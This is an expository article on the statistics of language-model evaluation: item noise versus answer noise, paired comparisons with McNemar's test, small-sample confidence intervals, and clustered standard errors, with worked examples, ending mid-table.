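# Paired comparisons, clustered errors, and the choice between more test items and more repeated samples in language-model evaluation

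## What an evaluation score estimates and where its noise comes from

An evaluation of a language model is a set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. An item may be an exam question, a programming problem, or a long task the model carries out with software tools. The evaluator gives the model each item, scores the answer (often 1 for right and 0 for wrong), and reports the average. Developers cite these averages to claim that a new model beats an old one, and buyers use them to choose between models.

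The average score depends partly on chance. A different set of equally suitable items would have given a somewhat different score. So would a second run on the same items, because a language model normally samples its words from a probability distribution and may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats an evaluation as an experiment and applies the statistics that other sciences use to plan and analyse experiments.

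Evaluators can reduce the noise in a score by adding items or by collecting more answers per item, and they do both. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, lists 3,000 questions with one answer each for a test of factual knowledge, 66 tasks with three attempts each for a test of work in a computer terminal, and 40 problems with five attempts each for a test of physics reasoning. The last two tests need almost the same number of attempts, 198 and 200, but divide them differently between items and repeats.

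### Means, standard errors and power

The raw result for one model is a table with n rows, one per item, and K columns, one per answer. Here is a small example with n = 4 and K = 3.

| Item | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Item mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The mean score is 0.50. Variance, the usual measure of spread around a mean, is the average squared distance from that mean. Its square root is the standard deviation. The toy table has spread both between the item means and among the answers within items 2 and 3.

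The standard error is the standard deviation of the mean score. It measures how far the mean would typically move if someone repeated the whole evaluation. Miller estimates it by dividing the variance of the n item means by n and taking the square root. In the toy table the item means have a variance of 0.185, so the standard error is √(0.185/4), or about 0.22.

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the mean to 1.96 above it. If one repeated the experiment many times, about 95 in 100 of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. For the toy table the interval is 0.50 ± 0.42, which is too wide to be useful. The multiplier 1.96 is also unreliable here, because it comes from an approximation that needs many more than four items. Published charts often show narrower error bars. Epoch AI, a research group that runs most models 16 times on the science test GPQA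 Diamond, plots one standard error either side of the mean. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Ian Arawjo objects to this practice because a bar of that length has only about a 68% chance of containing the true value, while readers assume it is close to certain.

Statistical power, which evaluators consider when planning an evaluation, is the probability of detecting a true difference of a given size between two models. "Detecting" usually means that the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero. By convention, evaluators aim for 80% power, which under Miller's sample-size formula requires a true difference of about 2.8 times the standard error of the estimated difference. The smallest true difference that meets this requirement is called the minimum detectable effect. Finding no difference in a low-power evaluation is weak evidence that the two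 models are equally good.

### Splitting the variance in two

Miller begins with a supposition: the evaluator drew the items at random from a very large, unseen population of possible items. Each item i then has an expected score x_i, the average the model would reach on it over endless attempts. The score of the k-th answer is

s_ik = x_i + ε_ik,

where ε_ik is a random part that averages zero. If a model solves some problem 70% of the time, x_i is 0.7, and a single attempt gives ε = +0.3 (success) or ε = −0.7 (failure).

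The item noise, σ_b², is the variance of the expected scores x_i across the population of items. The answer noise, σ_w², is the variance of ε on a single item, averaged over items. For scores of 0 and 1, the answer variance on an item is x_i(1 − x_i), which is largest when the model succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

To get from there to the variance of the mean score, take a single item and average its K answers. With the item held fixed, this average has expected value x_i, and its variance is that of one answer divided by K, because averaging K independent draws divides the variance by K. Now let the item vary as well. The law of total variance states that the variance of any quantity equals the variance of its conditional expectation plus the expectation of its conditional variance. Conditioning on the item gives

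Var(item mean) = σ_b² + σ_w²/K.

The mean score averages n such item means. The items are independent draws, so the variance falls by a further factor of n:

**Var(mean score) = (σ_b² + σ_w²/K)/n**

Adding items shrinks both terms of the variance, but sampling more answers per item shrinks only the second, so the variance cannot fall below σ_b²/n however many times the model answers each item.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these two parts data variance and prediction variance. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, call them epistemic and aleatoric.

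Item noise is the harder of the two to recognize, because rerunning the same items never reveals it. In Wang's example, model A gets 50 out of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. Both models are deterministic, so a rerun would produce the same scores. But if A has an even chance of being right on a newly drawn question, its number of correct answers out of 100 has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. If the two models are right on unrelated questions, as Wang supposes, the random draw of questions could easily give B a lead of two even if B were no better than A.

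The formula covers only these two sources of chance. It treats the prompt wording, the software around the model and the grading method as fixed. If any of these could reasonably have been different, the score has further uncertainty that adding items will not remove. This further uncertainty can be large. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) studied evaluations graded by other language models. In a safety test with three such judges, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Across the study's safety and political-ideology applications, conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that included the additional sources of uncertainty.

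### A worked case: difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 1

Miller's own illustration puts numbers on the formula. Scores are 0 or 1, and the expected scores x_i are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so that the items range evenly from hopeless to trivial. For a uniform variable the mean of x is 1/2 and the mean of x² is 1/3. Hence

σ_b² = 1/3 − (1/2)² = 1/12,

σ_w² = E[x(1 − x)] = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

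The two add up to 1/4, as they must, because a single 0/1 score with mean 1/2 always has variance 1/4. Answer noise is twice item noise in this case. Dividing the variance at K answers by the variance at one answer gives

(1/12 + 1/(6K)) / (1/4) = (1 + 2/K)/3.

The table adds the standard error for an evaluation of n = 100 items.

| Answers per item (K) | Variance relative to K = 1 | Standard error, n = 100 |
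|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 2/3 | 4.1 points |
| 4 | 1/2 | 3.5 points |
| 6 | 4/9 | 3.3 points |
| no limit | 1/3 | 2.9 points |

The second answer removes a third of the variance. The next two together remove another sixth, and the two after that only an eighteenth.

How much repeated answers reduce the variance of the score depends on how difficulty is spread across items, which the mean score doesn't show. If the mean is 1/2 because the model always solves half the items and never solves the rest, σ_b² is 1/4, σ_w² is zero, and repeated answers don't reduce the variance at all. If the model instead has an even chance on every item, σ_b² is zero, and six answers per item cut the variance to a sixth. With one answer per item, these cases all produce about half ones and half zeros, so an evaluator needs at least two answers on some of the items to tell them apart.

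Real tests with similar averages do differ in this way. In *New Report*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes two task sets from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. One consists of word problems about small tables of data, and the other consists of logical arguments that the model must judge valid or invalid. NIST reports that the models were more consistent from one attempt to the next on the table problems, but their performance varied more from one table problem to another, so the table problems had more item noise and less answer noise than the logical arguments.

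### Two things a score can estimate

Everything above assumes that the items represent a larger population. An evaluator doesn't have to assume this, but the choice changes the standard error, so the evaluator has to decide before calculating it.

Under the population target, the quantity of interest is the average score over all items of the kind from which the test items came. Both terms of the variance formula apply. Under the fixed-benchmark target, the quantity of interest is the average expected score over exactly the items in the benchmark. The x_i are then constants. Anyone repeating the evaluation would use the same items, so the differences between them, however wide, contribute no sampling error. Only answer noise is left:

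Var(mean score, fixed benchmark) = σ_w²/(nK),

with σ_w² now averaged over the benchmark's own items. In the uniform case with 100 items, the standard error for the fixed benchmark is 4.1 points at one answer per item and 1.7 points at six, against 5.0 and 3.3 for the population. With enough answers it goes to zero, since the evaluator would eventually know each x_i exactly.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published as NIST report AI 800-3, draws this distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark. The report evaluates 22 models on three benchmarks. For GPQA Diamond, NIST notes that intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the selection of items, and that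 some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual standard error formula, the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

Keller and colleagues also fit generalized linear mixed models, regressions that treat each question's difficulty as a random quantity. These gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions about the data.

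Zhou and colleagues measured what happens when an analyst doesn't choose which target to estimate. They ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times each, and computed a confidence interval that treats all 495 of a model's answers as independent. For the typical model, that interval was about half the correct width for performance on new problems and about twice the correct width for performance on those 99.

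*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) treats the fixed benchmark as the target when reporting results on a published test, auditing a fixed collection such as an item bank, or comparing two models on the same problems. The population is the target when the problems stand in for a wider class of tasks. Wang, by contrast, says item noise can be ignored when people care about the specific questions, as with a famous unsolved problem or a driving-theory test whose questions are public. Wang argues that on most evaluations people care about the underlying ability, so item noise has to be counted.

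The two disagree about how to compare models, which is the most common use of an evaluation, but the disagreement mostly goes away once someone writes out the claim. The claim could be that model A has a higher expected score than model B on the 500 items of a fixed benchmark, or that A is better across the population of similar problems. Someone choosing a model will use it on problems outside the benchmark, so the second claim is usually the one that matters, and it needs the wider interval.

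The population target also has a weakness, because benchmark items are rarely drawn at random from a defined population. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent public problems from the programming site LeetCode, and for that reason they call the population reading of their data an idealisation. The wider interval accounts for chance variation from random sampling, but not for systematic differences between the benchmark's items and the tasks people have in mind.

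There is also an intermediate case, common when evaluations are expensive: the benchmark is fixed, but the evaluator runs only some of it. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, work in this setting, choosing which questions to ask so as to estimate accuracy on the full set under a limited number of queries. Item noise returns here, since another subset would have given another score, but in reduced form. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) contains the result for simple random subsets. If the evaluator runs n items out of N₀, the variance of the mean is

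(1 − n/N₀)σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nK).

Running 100 items of a 500-item benchmark keeps 80% of the variance from item sampling. In the uniform case with one answer per item, the standard error is 4.8 points, only slightly below the 5.0 points for an unlimited population. Both earlier formulas are special cases of this one. When n = N₀, the first term vanishes and leaves the formula for a fixed benchmark, and as N₀ grows without limit, the expression becomes the population formula.

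How should an evaluator divide a fixed budget between new test items and more answers to existing ones?

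## Comparing two models on the same items

Evaluators usually want to measure the difference between two models. Wang uses an example with two exams to explain why both models should answer the same items. If model A scores 50% on this year's exam and model B scores 60% on last year's, last year's questions may have been easier. If both models take the same exam, a difference in exam difficulty can't explain the ten-point gap, so the gap is stronger evidence that B is better.

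The analysis also has to make use of the shared items. Many reports print one standard error per model, and a reader who wants to compare two models can combine them:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

This unpaired analysis is the only option when two developers ran different subsets of a benchmark or published only averages. When item-level scores are available, it wastes information because it treats the models as if they had answered separate sets of items.

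### Why pairing reduces the variance

In a paired analysis, the evaluator subtracts B's score from A's on each item and treats the n differences as a single column of data. The mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, so the estimate is the same as in an unpaired analysis, but the standard error is now the standard deviation of the differences divided by √n.

To see how the two analyses relate, write each score as a deviation from its own mean and square the difference:

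**Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)**

The covariance is the average product of the two models' deviations from their own average scores. It is positive when A and B tend to score above their averages on the same items.

Each score is an expected score plus a random part, s_A = x_A + ε_A and s_B = x_B + ε_B, so the covariance has four pieces. The two that pair an expected score with a random part are zero, because ε averages zero on every item. The piece that pairs ε_A with ε_B is also zero as long as the models sample their answers independently (an evaluator can break this independence on purpose by giving both models the same random numbers). That leaves

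Cov(s_A, s_B) = Cov(x_A, x_B).

So with independent sampling, the whole gain from pairing comes from the models' agreement about which items are hard. For K_A answers per item from model A and K_B from model B, the full formula is

**Var(mean difference) = (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/n, with ω² = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B)**

The difference variance ω² measures how much the true gap between the models changes from item to item. If A's expected score is three points above B's on every item, ω² is zero, however widely the items differ in difficulty. If the items that were hard for one model were easy for the other, the covariance would be negative and the paired standard error would be larger than the unpaired one. This is unlikely because language models tend to do badly on the same items.

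In Miller's example with no answer noise, two models have expected scores spread uniformly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. Each model's scores have a variance of 1/12, so the unpaired variance is 1/6. The covariance is 0.5 × 1/12 = 1/24, and subtracting it twice leaves 1/12, half the unpaired value. Miller instead prints 1/9 and a reduction of "1/3". This error also raises the sample size in a later example from about 727 items to 969.

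Pairing reduces variance much less when each model gives a single answer scored 0 or 1. With the same expected scores and the same correlation between them, each model's variance is now 1/4 while the covariance is still 1/24, so pairing lowers the variance of the difference from 1/2 to 5/12, a reduction of only a sixth. Even if the two models had identical expected scores on every item, the reduction would be only a third, because the remaining variance is answer noise, which pairing can't remove.

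Miller suggests that reports give the correlation between two models' scores along with their standard errors. A reader can then recover the paired result without the item-level data:

SE(A − B, paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_A·SE_B),

where r is the correlation. With standard errors of 0.7 points each and r = 0.5, the unpaired standard error is 0.99 points and the paired one is 0.7.

### Counting disagreements

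With one answer per item and scores of 0 or 1, the paired difference can only be +1 (A alone is right), −1 (B alone is right) or 0 (both are right or both are wrong). Let q_A and q_B be the shares of items that only A and only B gets right. The mean difference is q_A − q_B. The squared difference is 1 wherever exactly one model is right, so its mean is q_A + q_B. A variance is the mean square minus the squared mean, which gives

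**Var(A − B) = q_A + q_B − (q_A − q_B)²**

When two models have similar overall scores, the last term is tiny, so the variance is close to the share of items on which their scores differ.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, work through counts from 161 cancer patients, each recorded as showing a complete response or not before and after a treatment. The same counts could just as well describe two models on 161 items:

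| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 59 | 16 | 75 |
| A wrong | 6 | 80 | 86 |
| Total | 65 | 96 | 161 |

Model A scores 46.6% and model B 40.4%, a difference of 6.2 points. The unpaired standard error is 5.5 points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from −4.6 to 17.0. In the paired analysis, q_A = 16/161 and q_B = 6/161, so the variance is 0.133 and the standard error is 2.9 points. The paired interval runs from 0.6 to 11.8 and excludes zero.

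The sign test gives nearly the same result. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a fair coin toss between them. A's wins minus B's wins would then have mean 0 and variance 22, the number of disagreements. A wins 16 of the 22, so the observed difference is 10, which is 10/√22 = 2.13 standard deviations from zero. The corresponding two-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the models were equal, is 0.033. McNemar's test is the sign test applied to paired 0/1 data.

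The paired standard error gives 2.16 instead of 2.13. The two differ because the sign test assumes that q_A − q_B is zero and so doesn't subtract its square. Wang shows that the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the items with replacement, has the same variance as the paired formula. On a large test, the choice among these methods makes little difference.

McNemar's test doesn't use the 139 items on which the models agree, but those items affect the size of the difference. If 1,000 items that both models fail were added, the p-value would stay at 0.033 while the difference would shrink from 6.2 points to 0.9. Reports should therefore give the difference and its confidence interval alongside the p-value.

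McNemar's test comes in several versions, which can disagree about a borderline result. The exact version adds up coin-toss probabilities instead of using a normal curve, and gives p = 0.053 for the counts above. The mid-p version does the same but gives the observed outcome half weight, and gives p = 0.035. Fagerland and colleagues calculated how often each version would report a difference when none existed, in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5% level, the exact version's false-positive rate averaged 2.0%. The normal-curve version's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though it never exceeded 5.4%, and the mid-p version's rate never exceeded 5%. Because the exact version is more conservative, it needed 49 pairs on average to detect a 25-point difference with 80% power, compared with 43 for mid-p.

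Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test and advise against ever reporting the exact test or the normal-curve version with a continuity correction, which approximates the exact test. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses the exact test below 25 disagreements and the corrected version above. This choice carries little risk of extra false positives, but users will miss some real differences that the mid-p test would have caught.

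McNemar's test needs a single 0 or 1 per model and item, so several answers to an item must first be combined. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a 268-question benchmark for research agents, takes a majority vote over three runs. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6, at 20.1%, beats GPT-5.2, at 10.6% (p < 0.001), but its lead over Gemini Flash, at 18.4%, is not significant (p = 0.243). The vote changes what the test compares, because a model that solves an item one time in five gets a correct majority only about one time in ten. To compare average expected scores, it is better to average each model's scores on each item and apply the paired standard error to the differences between these item means. *evalci* also has a permutation test for such fractional scores. It randomly flips the sign of each item's difference many times and checks how often the resulting mean is at least as far from zero as the observed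 one.

### How much pairing gains in practice

Wang works out the gain for HumanEval, a test of 164 Python programming problems, for models that solve about half of them.

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer | 4 points | 8 points |
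| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The figure of 12 comes from rounding. The standard error is closer to 5.5 points, which makes the threshold 11. Wang notes that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models gave unpaired intervals of about ±7 points on this test, and that many of the differences in the report's table are smaller than the resulting threshold of about 10 points.

The last column of the table gives the smallest observed difference that would be statistically significant. If the true difference were exactly that size, about half of all evaluations would miss it. The minimum detectable effect at 80% power is larger, at about 11 points for paired single answers and 3 to 6 points for paired averages.

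Wang then measured the paired variance for all pairs of models on a range of benchmarks, and found a regularity. With one answer per item,

**Var(A − B) ≈ p(1 − p)**

where p is the accuracy of either model. The standard error of the difference is therefore about the same as the standard error of one model's score, and the variance is half the unpaired value. This gives readers a quick check on published results for which nobody has released item-level scores. On a benchmark of 500 tasks where two models score around 70%, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.21/500), or 2 points, so a lead of less than 4 points could easily be chance.

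Wang's explanation assumes that, on each item, both models have the same expected score u, so ω² is zero and only answer noise remains. It also assumes that u follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution across items, a U-shaped curve with mean p that puts many items near 0 and many near 1. The variance of u is then p(1 − p)/2. The total variance of a 0/1 score is p(1 − p), so answer noise must make up the other half. Each model contributes p(1 − p)/2 of answer noise to the variance of the difference, for a total of p(1 − p).

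The same assumption explains most of the HumanEval table. At p = 1/2, item noise and answer noise each contribute 1/8 to a model's variance, so the unpaired variance for two models is 1/2. Averaging many answers removes the answer noise, and pairing removes the item noise. Either step alone halves the variance to 1/4 and lowers the standard error from 5.5 points to 3.9. Doing both would lower it to zero if the same items were equally hard for both models, but real models differ somewhat in which items are hard for them, so some variance remains.

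The rule is an empirical fit, and difficulty may not follow this curve. If difficulty were uniform, for instance, two identical models would have a paired variance of 1/3, not 1/4. Wang reports that the Beta curve closely matches the observed spread of item accuracies on the benchmarks MATH500 and SWE-bench Verified, and that the match could be improved by a separate allowance for items that every model fails. Wang also left out pairs of models more than five standard errors apart, so the rule applies to models of similar strength.

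The rule fails on tests where models can guess. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Wang found that the noise for models near chance level was closer to the unpaired value. This is because a model that guesses among four options has an expected score of 1/4 on every item, so there is no shared difficulty for pairing to remove, and the variance is 2p(1 − p). Data in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) show an intermediate case. Six small open models scored between 24% and 29% on 1,497 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The paired standard error was 1.28 points, which implies a variance of 0.245 per item. The rule predicts about 0.19, and the unpaired formula about 0.39.

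Wang lists a few other exceptions. Two results on SWE-bench Verified deviated from the curve because SWE-Fixer, the system that produced them, applied a deterministic filter where others would have drawn a new answer. Llama models served with vLLM gave more repeatable answers than expected, which Wang attributes to faulty settings. An evaluator with item-level scores doesn't need the rule, because they can compute the paired variance in one line of code.

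### Leaderboards with one error bar per model

A leaderboard usually prints one error bar per model, and readers compare two models by looking at their bars. In general, no set of bars can give the right answer for every pair. For example, suppose four models have equal accuracy, so that the paired variance is the share of items on which two models' scores differ. Models 1 and 2 come from one family, and models 3 and 4 from another. Models in the same family differ on 5% of items, while models from different families differ on 30%.

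The bars would work only if each model had its own variance v and the two values for any pair added up to that pair's paired variance. The pairs within families require v₁ + v₂ = 0.05 and v₃ + v₄ = 0.05, so the four values must add up to 0.10. The pairs across families require v₁ + v₃ = 0.30 and v₂ + v₄ = 0.30, so the same four values must also add up to 0.60, which is impossible.

Some leaderboards choose one model as a baseline and give every other model the error bar of its paired difference from that baseline. Wang criticises Chatbot Arena and the code benchmark CRUXEval for this, because two similar models may both differ a lot from the baseline but very little from each other, which makes their bars far too wide for comparing the two. In practice, Wang found that this almost never happens with the total noise of single answers, so the p(1 − p) rule works there and a bar based on accuracy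 alone is tolerable. The same doesn't hold for heavily averaged scores, because averaging removes the answer noise and leaves ω², which depends on the particular pair.

A leaderboard also allows many comparisons at once. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. At least one pair differed significantly in 19.2% of the simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4.2%.

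On the MMLU-Pro data, five of the 15 pairwise differences among six models were significant at the 5% level, and three remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Unpaired tests also flagged five pairs, so pairing mattered less here than the correction. One of the three remaining differences, between Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, was not significant under a mixed-effects model, another reasonable method, which gave a p-value of 0.0034 against a cutoff of 0.0033.

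### Small tests

The multiplier 1.96 rests on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that tests with fewer than a few hundred items are often too small for the theorem to apply. They simulated evaluations with known true accuracies and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value. For a single model on 100 items, the nominal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and the rate was lower for smaller tests.

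The failure is easiest to see when accuracy is 0% or 100%. If a model gets 20 out of 20 items right, the estimated standard error is zero, so the normal interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which uses the standard error implied by each candidate accuracy instead of the observed one, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. For this model, both have a lower limit of about 84%.

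Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian method for comparing two models, A and B, on the same items. It uses four counts: the items both models got right, those only A got right, those only B got right, and those both got wrong. The method draws 10,000 random combinations of A's accuracy, B's accuracy and the correlation between the models, with positive correlations more likely than negative. It weights each combination by how well it predicts the four counts, redraws from the weighted set, and reports the middle 95% of the differences in accuracy. In simulations of small tests, this range covered the true difference much more reliably than the paired normal interval. When the two models were equally accurate, however, the two methods had very similar coverage. The Bayesian method's advantage grew with the true difference, so it helps more with estimating how far apart two models are than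 with avoiding a false claim that they differ.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compares methods in newer simulations of tests with 15 to 100 items. For paired 0/1 scores, it recommends the simpler Bonett–Price interval, together with the mid-p version of McNemar's test. The Bonett–Price interval is the paired normal interval with one imaginary disagreement added in each direction, so that n becomes n + 2. Arawjo found that this interval had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, which deteriorates beyond about 125 items.

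Suppose models A and B answer the same 30 items, and A alone is right on four while B alone is right on none. The ordinary paired interval for A's lead runs from 1 to 25 points, which excludes zero. Adding one imaginary disagreement in each direction changes the counts to 5 and 1 out of 32, and the interval then runs from −2 to 27 points, which includes zero. The mid-p test is also inconclusive (p = 0.06), because four disagreements are very little evidence even when they all favor A.

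Arawjo also warns strongly against bootstrap intervals on tests with fewer than 100 items. In the simulated 0/1 comparisons, the basic bootstrap interval contained the true difference 63% of the time at 15 items and 89% at 100. Those simulations deliberately included extreme cases, such as pairs where nearly every disagreement favours the same model. On samples from real benchmark results, it did so 83% of the time at 15 items, 91% at 30 and 95.5% at 100. So the warning is well founded for very small tests, but less so for a typical benchmark of 100 items.

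Wang similarly replies to Bowyer and colleagues that, at 100 items, the errors of the normal approximation are significant only in the tails, meaning at high confidence levels. The 92.5% coverage fits this reading fairly well. An otherwise correct interval would have that coverage if its multiplier were 1.78 instead of 1.96, which would make it about a tenth too narrow. With 100 items, an evaluator should not take a p-value of one in a million literally or build much on a p-value of 0.04, but a clear difference will show up under any of these methods. For 0/1 scores, the Bonett–Price interval requires nothing extra and converges to the ordinary paired interval as the test grows, so there is little reason not to use it by default.

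None of these small-sample corrections helps if the items are not independent, as when a benchmark asks ten questions about the same passage.

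## Standard errors when observations come in groups

Suppose a reading test has ten questions on each of 20 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong, so the model's first few answers on a passage partly predict the rest. Each additional question on that passage therefore adds less information than a question on a new passage would. The standard errors described so far treat all 200 questions as independent draws, so they are too small for this test.

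Pasting four copies of a results file into one table would add no information and leave the mean unchanged, but the usual formula would halve the standard error because it would count four times as many observations. Questions about the same passage fall somewhere between copies and independent draws. Statisticians call such a group of related observations a cluster.

### Adding up residuals within clusters

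The usual remedy is the clustered standard error, which is routine in economics. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, explain it for regressions, and Miller (a different one) adapts it to language-model evaluations. For a mean over N observations, the calculation has four steps:

1. Subtract the overall mean from each score. What remains is that observation's residual, u.
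2. Add up the residuals within each cluster.
3. Square each cluster's total and add the squares.
4. Take the square root and divide by N.

**SE(clustered) = √[Σ_c (Σ_i u_ic)²] / N**

Here u_ic is the residual of observation i in cluster c. Squaring the sum of a cluster's residuals gives the square of each residual plus the products of every pair. The squares alone would give the ordinary standard error, except with N in place of N − 1 in the divisor. The products are positive on average when scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the two standard errors agree.

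The formula leaves out products of residuals from different clusters because it assumes that clusters are independent. Cameron and Miller point out that including every product would always give a variance of zero, because the residuals add up to zero over the whole data set.

For a paired comparison, the steps are the same, but each score is model A's score on an item minus model B's, and each residual is that difference minus the mean difference. Here is an invented test with four passages and four questions on each.

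| Passage | A's scores | B's scores | Total of A's residuals | Differences (A − B) | Total of difference residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | +2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | +2 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1 |

Model A's mean is 0.5, so each of its residuals is +0.5 or −0.5, and the four on passage 1 add up to +2. The squared totals for the four passages are 4, 1, 1 and 4, which add up to 10, so the clustered standard error is √10/16 = 0.198. If we ignore the clusters, the 16 squared residuals add up to 4, and the standard error is √4/16 = 0.125.

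A leads B by 25 points. For the differences, the squared totals add up to 6, so the clustered standard error is √6/16, or 15.3 points, compared with √3/16, or 10.8 points, for the ordinary paired standard error. The ordinary 95% interval, from 4 to 46 points, excludes zero, but the clustered interval, from −5 to 55, includes it. Three of A's four wins are on passage 1, so most of the evidence for its lead comes from a single passage.

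Pairing still reduces the standard error, which is 21.7 points in an unpaired clustered analysis of the same table. But clustered standard errors are still needed, because pairing only removes difficulty that the models share. A passage that suits A better than B affects all the differences in its cluster.

### The design effect

The cost of ignoring clusters depends on their size and on how similar the scores within them are. Suppose there are G clusters of m observations each, every observation has variance σ², and any two observations in the same cluster have correlation ρ, the intraclass correlation. A cluster's total then contains m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², counting each pair in both orders:

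Var(cluster total) = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The overall mean is the sum of G independent totals divided by N = Gm, so

**Var(mean) = (σ²/N) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]**

The first factor is the variance for N independent observations. The factor in brackets is called the design effect in survey sampling. It equals 1 when ρ is 0 and rises to m when ρ is 1, where each cluster counts as a single observation. In the invented table, clustering raises the variance of A's mean by a factor of 10/4 = 2.5, which corresponds to ρ = 0.5.

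Dividing N by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. Suppose a model answers 100 items five times each, and the correlation between answers to the same item is 0.74. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.74 = 3.96, so the 500 answers are as informative as about 126 independent ones. If the model's accuracy is 50%, the correct standard error is 4.5 points, only slightly smaller than the 5.0 points from a single answer per item. An analyst who treats all 500 answers as independent gets a standard error of 2.2 points, and the resulting nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 68% of the time.

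Even a weak correlation matters when clusters are large. Cameron and Miller give an example from a regression of earnings on state-level variables, with 18,946 people in 49 states. The correlation within states was only 0.032, but with about 387 people per state the design effect was 13.3, so the correct standard errors were 3.7 times the ordinary ones. Similarly, in a coding test with 50 tasks from each of ten software repositories, a correlation of 0.05 within repositories gives a design effect of 3.45.

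If clusters differ in size, the design effect replaces m − 1 with the average size minus 1, plus the variance of the sizes divided by their average. Suppose half the passages have 4 questions and half have 16. The average is 10 and the variance is 36, so the term is 9 + 36/10 = 12.6. At ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 4.8, compared with 3.7 if every passage had 10 questions.

### Items that share a source and answers that share an item

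In language-model evaluations, clusters arise in two ways. Items can share a source, such as a passage, a code repository, a problem translated into several languages, or a seed instruction rewritten into several variants. Repeated answers to the same item also form a cluster.

Repeated answers are easy to handle. If every item has K answers, the standard error from the first section, which uses the n item means, gives the same result as clustering all the answers by item. The K residuals of item i add up to K times the gap between that item's mean s̄_i and the overall mean s̄, and the K² then cancels:

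Σ K²(s̄_i − s̄)² / (nK)² = Σ (s̄_i − s̄)² / n².

The right-hand side is the squared standard error of the item means, except that it again has n in place of n − 1. With items as clusters, ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²), and substituting this into the design-effect variance above gives the formula from the first section, (σ_b² + σ_w²/K)/n.

The two methods differ when K varies across items, for example because some runs crashed. If a model gives one correct answer to one item and four wrong answers to another, the pooled mean is 20%, while the average of the item means is 50%. Averaging the item means is usually the right choice, since a crash shouldn't reduce an item's weight.

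Averaging the answers to each question does not remove the correlation between questions about the same passage. When a test has several answers per question and several questions per passage, the analyst should cluster standard errors at the highest level that the test's makers sampled, which here is the passage. Questions need no separate correction, because each passage's total already includes the products of deviations between answers to the same question.

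Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
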